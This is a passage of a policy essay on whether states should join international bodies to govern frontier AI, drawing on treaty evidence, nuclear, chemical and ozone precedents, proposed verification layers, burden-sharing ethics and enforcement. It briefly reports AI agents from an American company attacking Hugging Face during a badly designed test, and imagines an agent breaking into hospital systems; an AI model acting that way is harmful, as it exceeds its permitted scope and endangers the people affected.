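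Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies associating it with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and suffer little when they break them.

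Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the study's published protocol, set out the comparisons by policy area and enforcement in advance, so these patterns were not picked out after trying dozens of others.

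Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a new treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort unless it has enforcement mechanisms. This goes a little further than their evidence. A Z-statistic shows how confident researchers can be that an effect exists, and it can easily be low even when a treaty has a large effect on a rare event. For example, few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, so a treaty could prevent a war and hardly show up in the data. The averages also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol.

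Still, the finding about oversight weakens the hope that inspection alone will restrain an AI race. Inspection should be enough in an assurance game, where each state wants to slow down if its rival does, and the review doesn't separate such cases from those in which a state gains by cheating. But a government can't be sure which game it is in, so it shouldn't rely on inspection without penalties for cheating.

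Trade treaties are easier to enforce than an AI treaty would be. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has something to lose if it breaks its commitments. In disarmament, every state has an interest in whether each of the others complies, so independent inspection is important. Limits on frontier AI are closer to disarmament. If China trained a forbidden model, the United States could retaliate by training one too, but that would add to the danger.

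### Would states have behaved the same without the treaty?

States tend to join treaties they find easy to keep, so a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that treaties change what states do. Malawi, for example, could promise never to train a frontier model and would probably keep that promise, but making it would not change Malawi's behavior.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein tested whether treaty commitments change how states behave, using a rule of the International Monetary Fund. Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise not to restrict ordinary international payments, such as those for imports. Beth Simmons had found that countries which made this promise were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein found that the share of these countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years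 before they signed, and that from then on they behaved much like countries that had already signed. She concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain them.

The timing may have another explanation, though. The IMF usually waited until countries had relaxed their restrictions before urging them to sign, so some governments may have relaxed them in order to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen states, by attracting governments that are already willing, and constrain them, by making it harder for them to change their minds.

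The same question arises about the PNAS finding that studies measuring a treaty's effects from signing reported larger effects than studies measuring from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that governments influence one another while they negotiate. Another possibility is that governments sign after they have already decided to change. Either way, ratification seems to add less than supporters of treaties hope.

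The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a better test for AI because it asks states to give up something of great military value. *Signing Away the Bomb*, by the political scientist Jeff Kaplow, tries to explain why nearly every state belongs to the treaty and compliance is high, although it lacks many features of effective institutions, according to William & Mary's *Professor Kaplow Publishes New Book*. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that only North Korea left in the treaty's first 50 years and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

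*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, another article from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why this record is hard to interpret. Some members never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined under pressure from allies or to obtain civilian nuclear technology, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hindered them. The treaty constrained only the second group, but members of both groups have reason to say they never wanted the bomb. Of 13 statistical studies, six associated the treaty with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

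Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in a given year, and compared members with non-members that were very similar on that and other measures. The chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the two groups may have differed in ways nobody could measure. But CSIS notes that these hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. This is fairly good evidence that membership can matter even when national security is at stake, at least in a treaty with inspectors and some governments willing to punish violations.

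Compliance can also leave a state exposed. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and joined the NPT, and in return Russia pledged to respect its borders. Russia later broke that pledge by invading, and SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* describes how the invasion burdened the treaty's 2026 review conference. A state considering whether to give up a lead in AI will surely take Ukraine's experience into account.

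### Germs, gas and the ozone layer

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, the viability of an arms control agreement can depend on whether others can detect a significant violation, whether they detect it in time, and how they respond.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does badly on all three. It bans the weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, joined, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so for two decades the treaty mainly restrained countries that intended to comply. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection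 system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch violators and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shows how much inspection can add to a treaty. Members declare their stocks and factories, and international inspectors visit them. By 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors had verified the destruction. The convention also covers ordinary chemical plants, whose owners accepted inspection after negotiators agreed on ways to protect trade secrets.

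The Chemical Weapons Convention is weak at dealing with weapons that members don't declare. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. In February 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was still urging the world to help Syria's new government destroy leftover chemical weapons. Members can demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. The politics were also unusually favourable when governments drafted the treaty, because the Cold War had ended and the United States was dominant (European Leadership Network, 2024).

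The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success, having phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. The companies that made these chemicals could sell substitutes. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reports that some researchers describe ozone as a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that the parties wanted the same thing, and the Community met its targets quickly. Some governments would therefore have acted without the protocol, so it deserves credit for only part of the phase-out.

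Violations could also be detected without access to factories, because the emissions could be measured in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

### Which of these does AI resemble?

As with ozone-depleting chemicals, only a few companies make frontier AI. But a company that stopped making CFCs could sell a replacement, while a laboratory that gives up a training run may have nothing as good to offer. Atmospheric monitoring, which can detect banned CFC emissions, also wouldn't reveal a forbidden training run.

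Biology is closer to AI in other ways. The same research can produce a medicine or a weapon, and AI companies would worry about inspections exposing their secrets, much as American officials did in 2001. Most importantly, neither field has international inspectors. A treaty that limited frontier training today without creating them would repeat the Biological Weapons Convention's main mistake, and anyone who cheated in secret might gain far more from AI than from biological weapons.

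Governing AI more like chemical weapons depends on being able to verify compliance. Large data centres help, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are easier to count than the microbes used in biological weapons. But destroying a model is harder to verify than burning nerve agent, because inspectors can't confirm that nobody has kept a copy. Limits on new training are therefore more promising than agreements to destroy existing models.

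### Checking chips, training and deployment

The most detailed plan for verifying compliance is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. It considers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, either to develop models or to run them for large numbers of users. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers describe their declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Drawing on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, the paper describes six layers of checks, each of which could eventually be enough on its own.

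| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure such things as power use, and trusted computers compare it with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
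| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own agencies | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect the three that rely on hardware to remain unreliable until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) presents a more optimistic view, that verifying many agreements is likely feasible even if states need it very soon, though this would take substantial political will and some participation from the countries under inspection.

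The verification methods that are nearly ready, such as whistleblowing and interviews, probably work better in open societies. An engineer in California who reports a violation may lose a job, while one in Beijing who talks to foreign inspectors might go to prison. If a treaty relied on these methods, American officials could reasonably worry that it would expose American violations more reliably than Chinese ones. Hardware-based verification would work more equally in the two countries, so both have a reason to fund the research.

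Even perfect verification shows only that developers are following a rule, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, and not that the rule makes anyone safer. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so a limit on computing power that was strict when diplomats agreed on it may soon allow dangerous models.

Counting chips would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in a badly designed test. To catch that sort of failure, outsiders have to examine how a company works. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. The lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can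 verify, report on and independently audit. Their claim is most plausible for rules about process, such as whether a company tested a model before release or kept test machines off the internet, because an auditor invited into the company can already check these things. A halt would depend on proving that no one anywhere in a large country is training a forbidden model, which is much harder.

### How weak the present bodies are

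No existing AI body has inspectors, so the UN's scientific panel relies on what companies and investigators disclose. Its account of the Hugging Face attack appeared about two months afterwards, which is fast for the UN but too late to help stop an attack in progress. The investigators could read OpenAI's transcripts only because the company let them, and no international body could penalise a developer that refused. Karoum (2026), in *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture*, is right that AI is outpacing the institutions meant to govern it.

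A state that joins one of these bodies today therefore does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe directly, though it may still do some good by supplying evidence. But the risk of catastrophe is a much stronger reason for states to make verification possible than to join bodies that can't verify anything.

Governments can start developing and testing monitoring systems for AI before anyone drafts a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend funding research, running pilot programmes and paying experts to look for weaknesses in the proposed systems. The United States and China could each let the other's engineers test monitoring devices in one data centre that does no secret work. Neither would have to slow its AI development or accept a new global structure, and if the devices failed, both governments would find out before relying on them for their security.

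## Does the duty hold when leading powers stay out, and is it the same for every state?

The United States has rejected any global structure for governing AI, and China has not offered to open its laboratories to inspectors. Norway, Canada and Kenya may therefore have to decide whether to build a body that neither frontier state will join, and sceptics think such a body isn't worth building.

Thierer (2023) makes the sceptics' case in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a paper for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets. He calls control by a worldwide regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He expects no major power to "preemptively tie its hands" while its adversaries advance, openly or in secret, and he thinks pauses are futile because many countries will refuse them. He thinks the United States should work with others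 against threatening uses of AI while making sure it has whatever capabilities its adversaries have. He still accepts that treaties can help with some malicious uses, and he wants governments and developers to stay in constant contact.

Thierer's prediction is a little too strong. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons under a law of October 1992, according to the Arms Control Association, and China continued testing until 1996. But the United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, so it gave up little by stopping first. Thierer is probably right that no frontier state will accept a long halt on its own, but that is much weaker evidence about a treaty under which rivals would slow down together.

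Sceptics combine three objections to joining a body while leading powers stay out: that it would be useless, too burdensome and unfair. A state could have a good answer to one but not the others.

### Would joining be useless?

In *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, the philosopher Schwenkenbecher (2013) explains when a contribution is pointless with an example like this one: if it takes four people to lift a heavy wardrobe and only three are present, the three have no duty to lift their corners, though if the wardrobe is crushing someone they must find another way to help. She contrasts this with greenhouse gases, where every country's cuts help a little whatever the others do.

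Only some AI governance tasks require the leading powers to take part. If Norway, Canada and Kenya set up an authority to halt frontier training, it would have no such training to halt. But a better test for dangerous abilities is useful even if only one country pays for it, and so is research on the monitoring devices that inspectors would need. Countries can also draw others in. The September Call, for example, gained about ten more supporters in six weeks.

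Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, imagines a small country that delays repairs to its own infrastructure so it can set aside part of its budget to help build just global institutions. The other countries then pull out, and the money is wasted. She concludes that justice doesn't require a state to do its share when this is obviously pointless because others won't do theirs. She was writing about poverty, but her reasoning also applies to AI governance, so Kenya, for example, has no duty to pay for inspectors whom no frontier state will admit.

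Valentini limits this excuse in two ways. It applies only if the state is nearly certain that its efforts would fail. And unless the cause is plainly hopeless, the state should signal that it is willing to do its part, because otherwise every state may stay out in the false belief that no others would join. Kenya should therefore say publicly what kind of body it would join and on what terms, which requires few resources beyond a competent diplomat.

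The excuse is much weaker for a frontier state. Valentini describes a couple trapped in a cave by a boulder that a group of tourists could move together. None of the tourists is willing to help, and they all know this, so pushing alone would be futile. She accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that no individual tourist violates a duty to push, although they are all bad people. The American and Chinese governments might each try to make the same excuse by pointing to the other. But with only two tourists, neither could claim to know that pushing was futile before asking the other to help. Valentini herself suggests that expecting to fail may not excuse an actor as influential as China or the United States.

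### Would it cost too much?

Canada and Kenya have no frontier development to slow down, so joining would mainly require fees, staff and laws on reporting incidents. The greater danger for them is that joining would displease the United States. If the United States threatened to cut Kenyan companies off from American models, Kenya might reasonably wait until more countries had joined and could share the risk.

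A frontier state that joins could lose its lead, and the world might be worse off if a less careful developer took over. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are racing to build the first model powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if the careful developer builds it first and 15% if the careless one does. The careful developer has an 80% chance of being first, so the overall risk is 7%.

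If the careful developer slows down to do more safety work, it can cut the risk from its own model to 2%. The overall risk then falls to 5.9% if the developer keeps a 70% chance of being first, but rises to 8.5% if that chance drops to 50%. On these invented numbers, slowing down alone lowers the overall risk only if the careful developer keeps at least a 62% chance of being first.

One-sided restraint can therefore backfire, as the sceptics fear, but a developer with a comfortable lead has room for some. The argument also depends on knowing who is careless. American officials assume it is the Chinese, yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company. The example also gives no reason to stay out of a body that only shares warnings or test results.

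### Would it be unfair?

Suppose an AI inspectorate costs $500 million a year, roughly the regular budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its members split the cost the way UN members split the UN's regular budget. The United States would pay 22%. If it stays out, every other member has to pay about 28% more, and Canada's share rises from about $12.5 million to $16 million. Does Canada have a duty to pay the extra $3.5 million?

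Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, would say no. He thinks the duty to benefit others belongs to all of us together, and that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack*, asks the same question about countries that share fishing quotas or emissions targets. He thinks the responsibility stays with those who shirk it, so justice doesn't require the others to take it over. He accepts that the others may have a humanitarian obligation to do more, but thinks nobody may force them to. On his view, Canada would have a good reason to pay the extra money, but Malawi couldn't demand it.

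Many philosophers find this too lenient. *Partial Compliance Theory*, by Kugelberg and Stemplowska, takes a case from Peter Singer in which ten children are drowning in a pond and nine of the ten adults standing beside it leave. Hardly anyone thinks the remaining adult may save one child and go home, and Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some emergencies. Kugelberg and Stemplowska add a more general objection. If one adult rescues all ten children, the other nine have no one left to save, so what each person must do already depends on what others have done. It is hard to see why a person's duty should shrink when others do more but never grow when they do less.

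Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, argues that we must take up the slack when others don't do their share, and that shirkers wrong both the people they fail to help and the people who step in for them. This seems right. Canada should pay the extra $3.5 million if it will buy useful inspections. It would then have a legitimate complaint against the United States, but not against the Malawians whom the inspectors would protect. Schwenkenbecher thinks the case for doing extra is especially strong when failure would be both unjust and irreversible, as an AI catastrophe would be.

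The duty to take up the slack must have a limit, though. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024), a partial defence of Murphy, points out that people who favour this duty tend not to say where it ends. Canada can easily afford $16 million, but if most other rich countries also left, it couldn't be expected to fund the whole inspectorate. Canada could pay the American share of the budget, but it can't slow down OpenAI, so money can't replace every missing contribution.

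Murphy's limit is also of little help to the frontier states, because it applies to duties to help people, not duties to avoid harming them. Chinese carelessness wouldn't entitle the United States to let its own companies skip safety tests, just as a drunk driver can't defend himself by saying that other drivers are drunk too. Schwenkenbecher quotes a reply the philosopher Henry Shue made about climate change that also applies here. Shue said that refusing to do even your own fair share is "an entirely different matter" from refusing to do more than that until others do theirs.

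### Treaties that wait for named states

A state that fears being bound alone can make its commitment conditional, for example through a treaty that takes effect only when certain named states have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they all took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Any of these governments could ratify the treaty knowing that the full ban would not take effect until the other 43 had ratified it too.

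The same rule has kept the treaty out of force for thirty years. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 states have joined but nine of the 44 have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, North Korea and Pakistan have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Any one of them, including North Korea, can hold up the treaty for everyone else.

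One state's refusal can also lead others to refuse. After the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, some other governments tied their own decisions to the American one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation once cited a prediction that China would probably ratify if the United States did. Russia said it was withdrawing its ratification to "mirror" the American position.

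The states that have ratified the treaty can hold conferences on how to speed up the process, as UNODA's *History of the Treaty* explains, but they can't change the list by themselves. In the declaration from one such conference, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, they could only regret that the missing states had made no progress for many years.

Yet the treaty has not been a complete failure. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because the American moratorium came first. In late 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to start testing again. The treaty's most useful product may be the organisation that member states set up to prepare for it, which is still working to bring it into force (CTBTO, 2026). The organisation also runs a worldwide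 network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. However, inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

An AI treaty could keep the protection and avoid much of the deadlock by requiring only the United States and China to join before its limits on development take effect. Incident reporting, common tests and research on verification could begin without them, for example once 30 states had joined. The list of required countries would also need updating. If a third country began to develop frontier AI and refused to join, the treaty could let the United States and China suspend their limits.

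States can make conditional promises without a treaty too. Schwenkenbecher notes that Australia promised to cut its emissions by 5% by 2020 whatever other countries did, and by up to 15% or 25% if they agreed to do enough. A frontier state could require safety tests unconditionally and promise to slow down if its rival did. Such promises can encourage cooperation if others believe them. But Schwenkenbecher objects that Australia's unconditional promise was far below its fair share. A state may set conditions on restraint that would be dangerous or pointless alone, but not on precautions it owes whatever its rivals do.

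### Who owes more?

The duty is not the same for every state. The table gives a rough division.

| States | What they owe now | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier states, such as the United States and China | Safety rules at home, warnings about incidents, serious negotiations and help with verification | Slowing or halting development, until the rival does the same and inspectors can check |
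| States that control chips or chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands | Records of where chips and machines go, and help in making chips easier to monitor | Cutting off customers, until other suppliers will do so too |
| Other rich states, such as Norway and Canada | Money, experts and diplomatic work | Paying for inspections of frontier laboratories, until inspectors can get in |
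| Poorer states, such as Kenya and Malawi | A clear statement of the terms they would accept, and a refusal to shelter developers who are evading rules elsewhere | Limits on their own models, until they have a fair say in the rules |

The best reason for such differences is that some states contribute much more to the danger. Governments accepted this principle for climate change in 1992, when they agreed on "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but rich countries must take the lead. Jones (2023), in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, reports that the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and the whole of Africa about 3%. Contributions to the risk from frontier AI are even more unequal, but nobody can measure them the way we measure emissions. A careless laboratory with a weaker model may create more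 danger than a careful one with a stronger model. Judged by contribution, the frontier states therefore owe the most, but we can't calculate each one's exact share.

Some states can also reduce the risk far more easily than others, which is the main reason to ask more of those that control chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. Their records could help inspectors find hidden data centres. However, these states are less free to act than their position suggests, because ASML depends on American parts and Taiwan depends on American weapons. Taiwan also isn't a UN member, so it couldn't join a body open only to UN members. The World Trade Organization admitted it as a "separate customs territory", and an AI body would need some similar arrangement.

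Asking more of capable states would mean more work for any country that trains good inspectors, so Britain might regret having built such a strong AI Security Institute. This is a reason to pay Britain for the extra work rather than do without its help.

A state's benefits from frontier AI are harder to use as a measure of how much it should contribute. Norway develops no frontier models, but its state oil fund owns large stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft, so Norwegians profit from the AI boom. This is a good reason for Norway to contribute more than a country that gains little. But safety itself should not count as a benefit, because Malawi would then owe money for being spared a danger it did nothing to create.

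Past exclusion affects what other countries can demand of a state. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them, including 48 of the 54 in Africa. Kenya was one of the six African exceptions. Seven countries took part in all of them, the most possible, because one was a statement by the G7, which has only seven member countries. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the same UN report when he writes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important efforts.

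More countries take part now. Pakistan and Tanzania, which belonged to none of the seven initiatives, have signed the agreement founding WAICO, and every UN member can attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. If the Dialogue were counted, almost no country would be left out. But the right to attend a meeting gives a country little influence if it can't afford to send an expert, or if the important decisions are made elsewhere.

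If other countries write the rules without Malawi, any claim that Malawi must obey them is weaker. But AI would be no less dangerous to Malawians, and Malawi still wouldn't be justified in sheltering a reckless developer. Richer states that want Malawi to join should pay for its delegates and experts while the rules are still open to change. They should also check who will bear the burden of the rules. Jones notes that some climate policies encouraged farmers to turn food crops into ethanol, which raised food prices for poor people. Safety rules could similarly make AI tools too expensive for Malawian clinics.

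## What may be done about a state that refuses or leaves?

A state that leaves an international body can do more damage than one that never joined, because the other members have already relied on it. Suppose the United States and China agree to slow frontier development and open their data centres to each other's inspectors, and after two years the United States leaves and starts developing as fast as it can. China has lost two years of progress and shown the United States how its laboratories work, because it relied on an American promise. The duty to sustain a body is therefore harder to outweigh than the duty to join one.

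A member has to pay the dues it accepted, keep sending data such as incident reports, obey the rules until its departure takes effect, and give the others enough notice to adjust. A frontier state's reports matter more than its money, because no other member can supply them.

Leaving is sometimes justified. If inspectors found that China was secretly training forbidden models and the other members did nothing, the United States would not have to keep restraining itself. A state may also leave a body that no longer serves its purpose, or whose rules have become a severe burden, if it has first tried to change them. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty normally keeps the obligations it built up as a member.

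### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and identify the events.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing a military exercise in South Korea and the International Atomic Energy Agency's demand to inspect two more sites. During talks with the United States, it suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, saying it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. According to Bunn and Rhinelander in *NPT Withdrawal*, China prevented the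 Security Council from acting both times. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the Council could have stopped the withdrawal. The treaty's negotiators deliberately required departing states to explain their reasons to the Council, which may delay or forbid a withdrawal that threatens peace. The law professor Joyner, in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, replies that the words "if it decides" leave the judgment to the departing state, as long as it acts in good faith. He notes that when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause, it named no particular extraordinary event, and no government challenged it.

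Joyner has the better reading of the treaty, but the Security Council's powers come from the UN Charter, so it could order a state to admit inspectors whether or not that state had validly left. The obstacle in 2003 was China's veto, and an AI treaty that relied on the Council would face the same obstacle whenever a permanent member or its ally wanted to leave.

Germany suggested in 2004 that nuclear equipment and know-how a state had obtained through membership should remain under inspection after the state left. France wanted the state to return them. An AI body could attach similar conditions to chips, but they would hardly work for models, which are easy to copy.

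### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 organisations, 31 of them UN entities. The list in *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN climate convention, the UN's register of conventional arms and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. For the UN entities, withdrawal means only that the United States stops taking part in them or funding them, as far as the law permits. Some of them, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are UN offices that no state can join or leave.

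The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) alleges wasted money, poor results and threats to American sovereignty. It also says many of the bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". Poor results can justify leaving, but neither document specifies which complaint applies to which body, and the complaints are unlikely all to apply to the cotton committee.

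Later that month, the government gave more specific reasons for leaving the World Health Organization (WHO). CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) lists the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, and political influence from its member states. If accurate, these complaints are the right kind of reason for leaving. The United States also gave the required year's notice.

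The United States did not pay its World Health Organization (WHO) dues for 2024 and 2025, which came to $278 million, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. A WHO spokesperson told Clinical Trials Arena that the United States had reserved the right to leave on the condition that it met its obligations for the current financial year in full. RNZ (2026) reported that an American official denied that payment had to come first, and that the State Department said "the American people have paid more than enough". Even if the official is right about the timing, the United States still owes the money, because it was a full member throughout 2024 and had not yet given notice.

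The US government plans to work on disease surveillance with individual countries instead. Lawrence Gostin, an expert on health treaties, told Fortune (2026) that the government was unlikely to reach agreements with more than a couple of dozen countries, and he doubted that China would sign one. If he is right, the United States has left without a workable replacement.

### Asking for reasons and withholding benefits

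Other states' responses to a refusal or a departure can range from asking for a public explanation, which is the least coercive, to bombing a data centre. Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member vetoes a Security Council resolution, which gives that member a chance to defend its vote. The Assembly could hold a similar debate when a frontier state refuses to join an AI body or leaves one. Such a debate needs little justification, because a state that exposes others to danger owes them an explanation anyway.

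Members can also keep some benefits for themselves, as the parties to the fish stocks agreement do with access to fish. An AI body might reserve testing tools, training courses and committee seats for members, but it should not withhold warnings. If its staff learned that an AI agent had broken into hospital computer systems in a country that refused to join, the patients there would have as strong a claim to a warning as anyone else.

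### Trade measures

From 1990, the Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from countries that hadn't joined, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to them. A country could stay out and still avoid the ban by showing that it met the same limits. Every UN member has since joined, though substitute chemicals and funding for poorer countries also helped.

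Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modelled a much broader penalty. Members of his club charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and assumed that each would act in its own economic interest. Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff achieved all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a ton, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them.

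His example of the United States shows why. It assumes that the carbon price is $25 and that the other rich countries have joined. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without the tariff, the United States does better by staying out and letting other countries cut their emissions. The tariff makes joining the better choice, because staying out hurts American exports, while joining lets the United States profit from its own tariffs on the remaining non-members.

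Nordhaus's model is less encouraging for AI. It assumes that non-members don't retaliate, and the United States almost certainly would. In 2025 Trump ordered an investigation into foreign tax rules that fall disproportionately on American companies. The tariff also has to hurt a country more than the restraint does. At a carbon price of $100, most regions in the model preferred to pay the tariff, and even a 10% tariff didn't bring them all in. A president who expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution would probably also choose a tariff over a halt. A tariff might be enough to get a country to accept safety tests and incident reports, which are a much smaller sacrifice.

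Countries could instead restrict only the dangerous product, as the Montreal Protocol did. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wants every country to shut AI companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. A government can restrict sales on its own authority, as it already does with cars and medicines. But a company that lost the European market could keep training the same model in California, and Europeans would still be exposed if the model escaped.

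### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls can slow a state's frontier AI development. Since 2019 the Dutch government has not let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Refusing to supply someone is usually easier to justify than hurting them, and the Netherlands has no duty to equip a laboratory that endangers Dutch people.

But the United States currently limits China's access to chips to stay ahead, not to press it to join an international body, and China could not get the limits lifted by accepting inspectors. To serve as enforcement, the controls would have to end once China accepted the same rules as everyone else. The United States can't credibly offer this while it rejects those rules for itself.

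Economic sanctions go further and cut off ordinary trade and finance. The Security Council imposed them on North Korea after its nuclear tests of 2006 and 2009, as the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) describes. North Korea has tested four more weapons since, and the sanctions have also hurt people who had no say in the programme. Similar sanctions on the United States are hard to imagine, since it could veto them in the Council and much of the world's trade is conducted in dollars.

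### Force and the Baruch Plan

The first attempt to write punishment into a treaty on a new technology came in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. States that broke the rules would be punished swiftly, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

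The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with a ban on the weapons first and controls afterwards, and it refused to give up its veto. To Moscow, the plan looked like a way to keep the American monopoly while a UN majority friendly to Washington decided whom to punish. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

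Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected any plan. Even if he had accepted the clause on punishment, it could not have done much, because punishing a great power that broke the rules would have meant a world war, with or without a veto.

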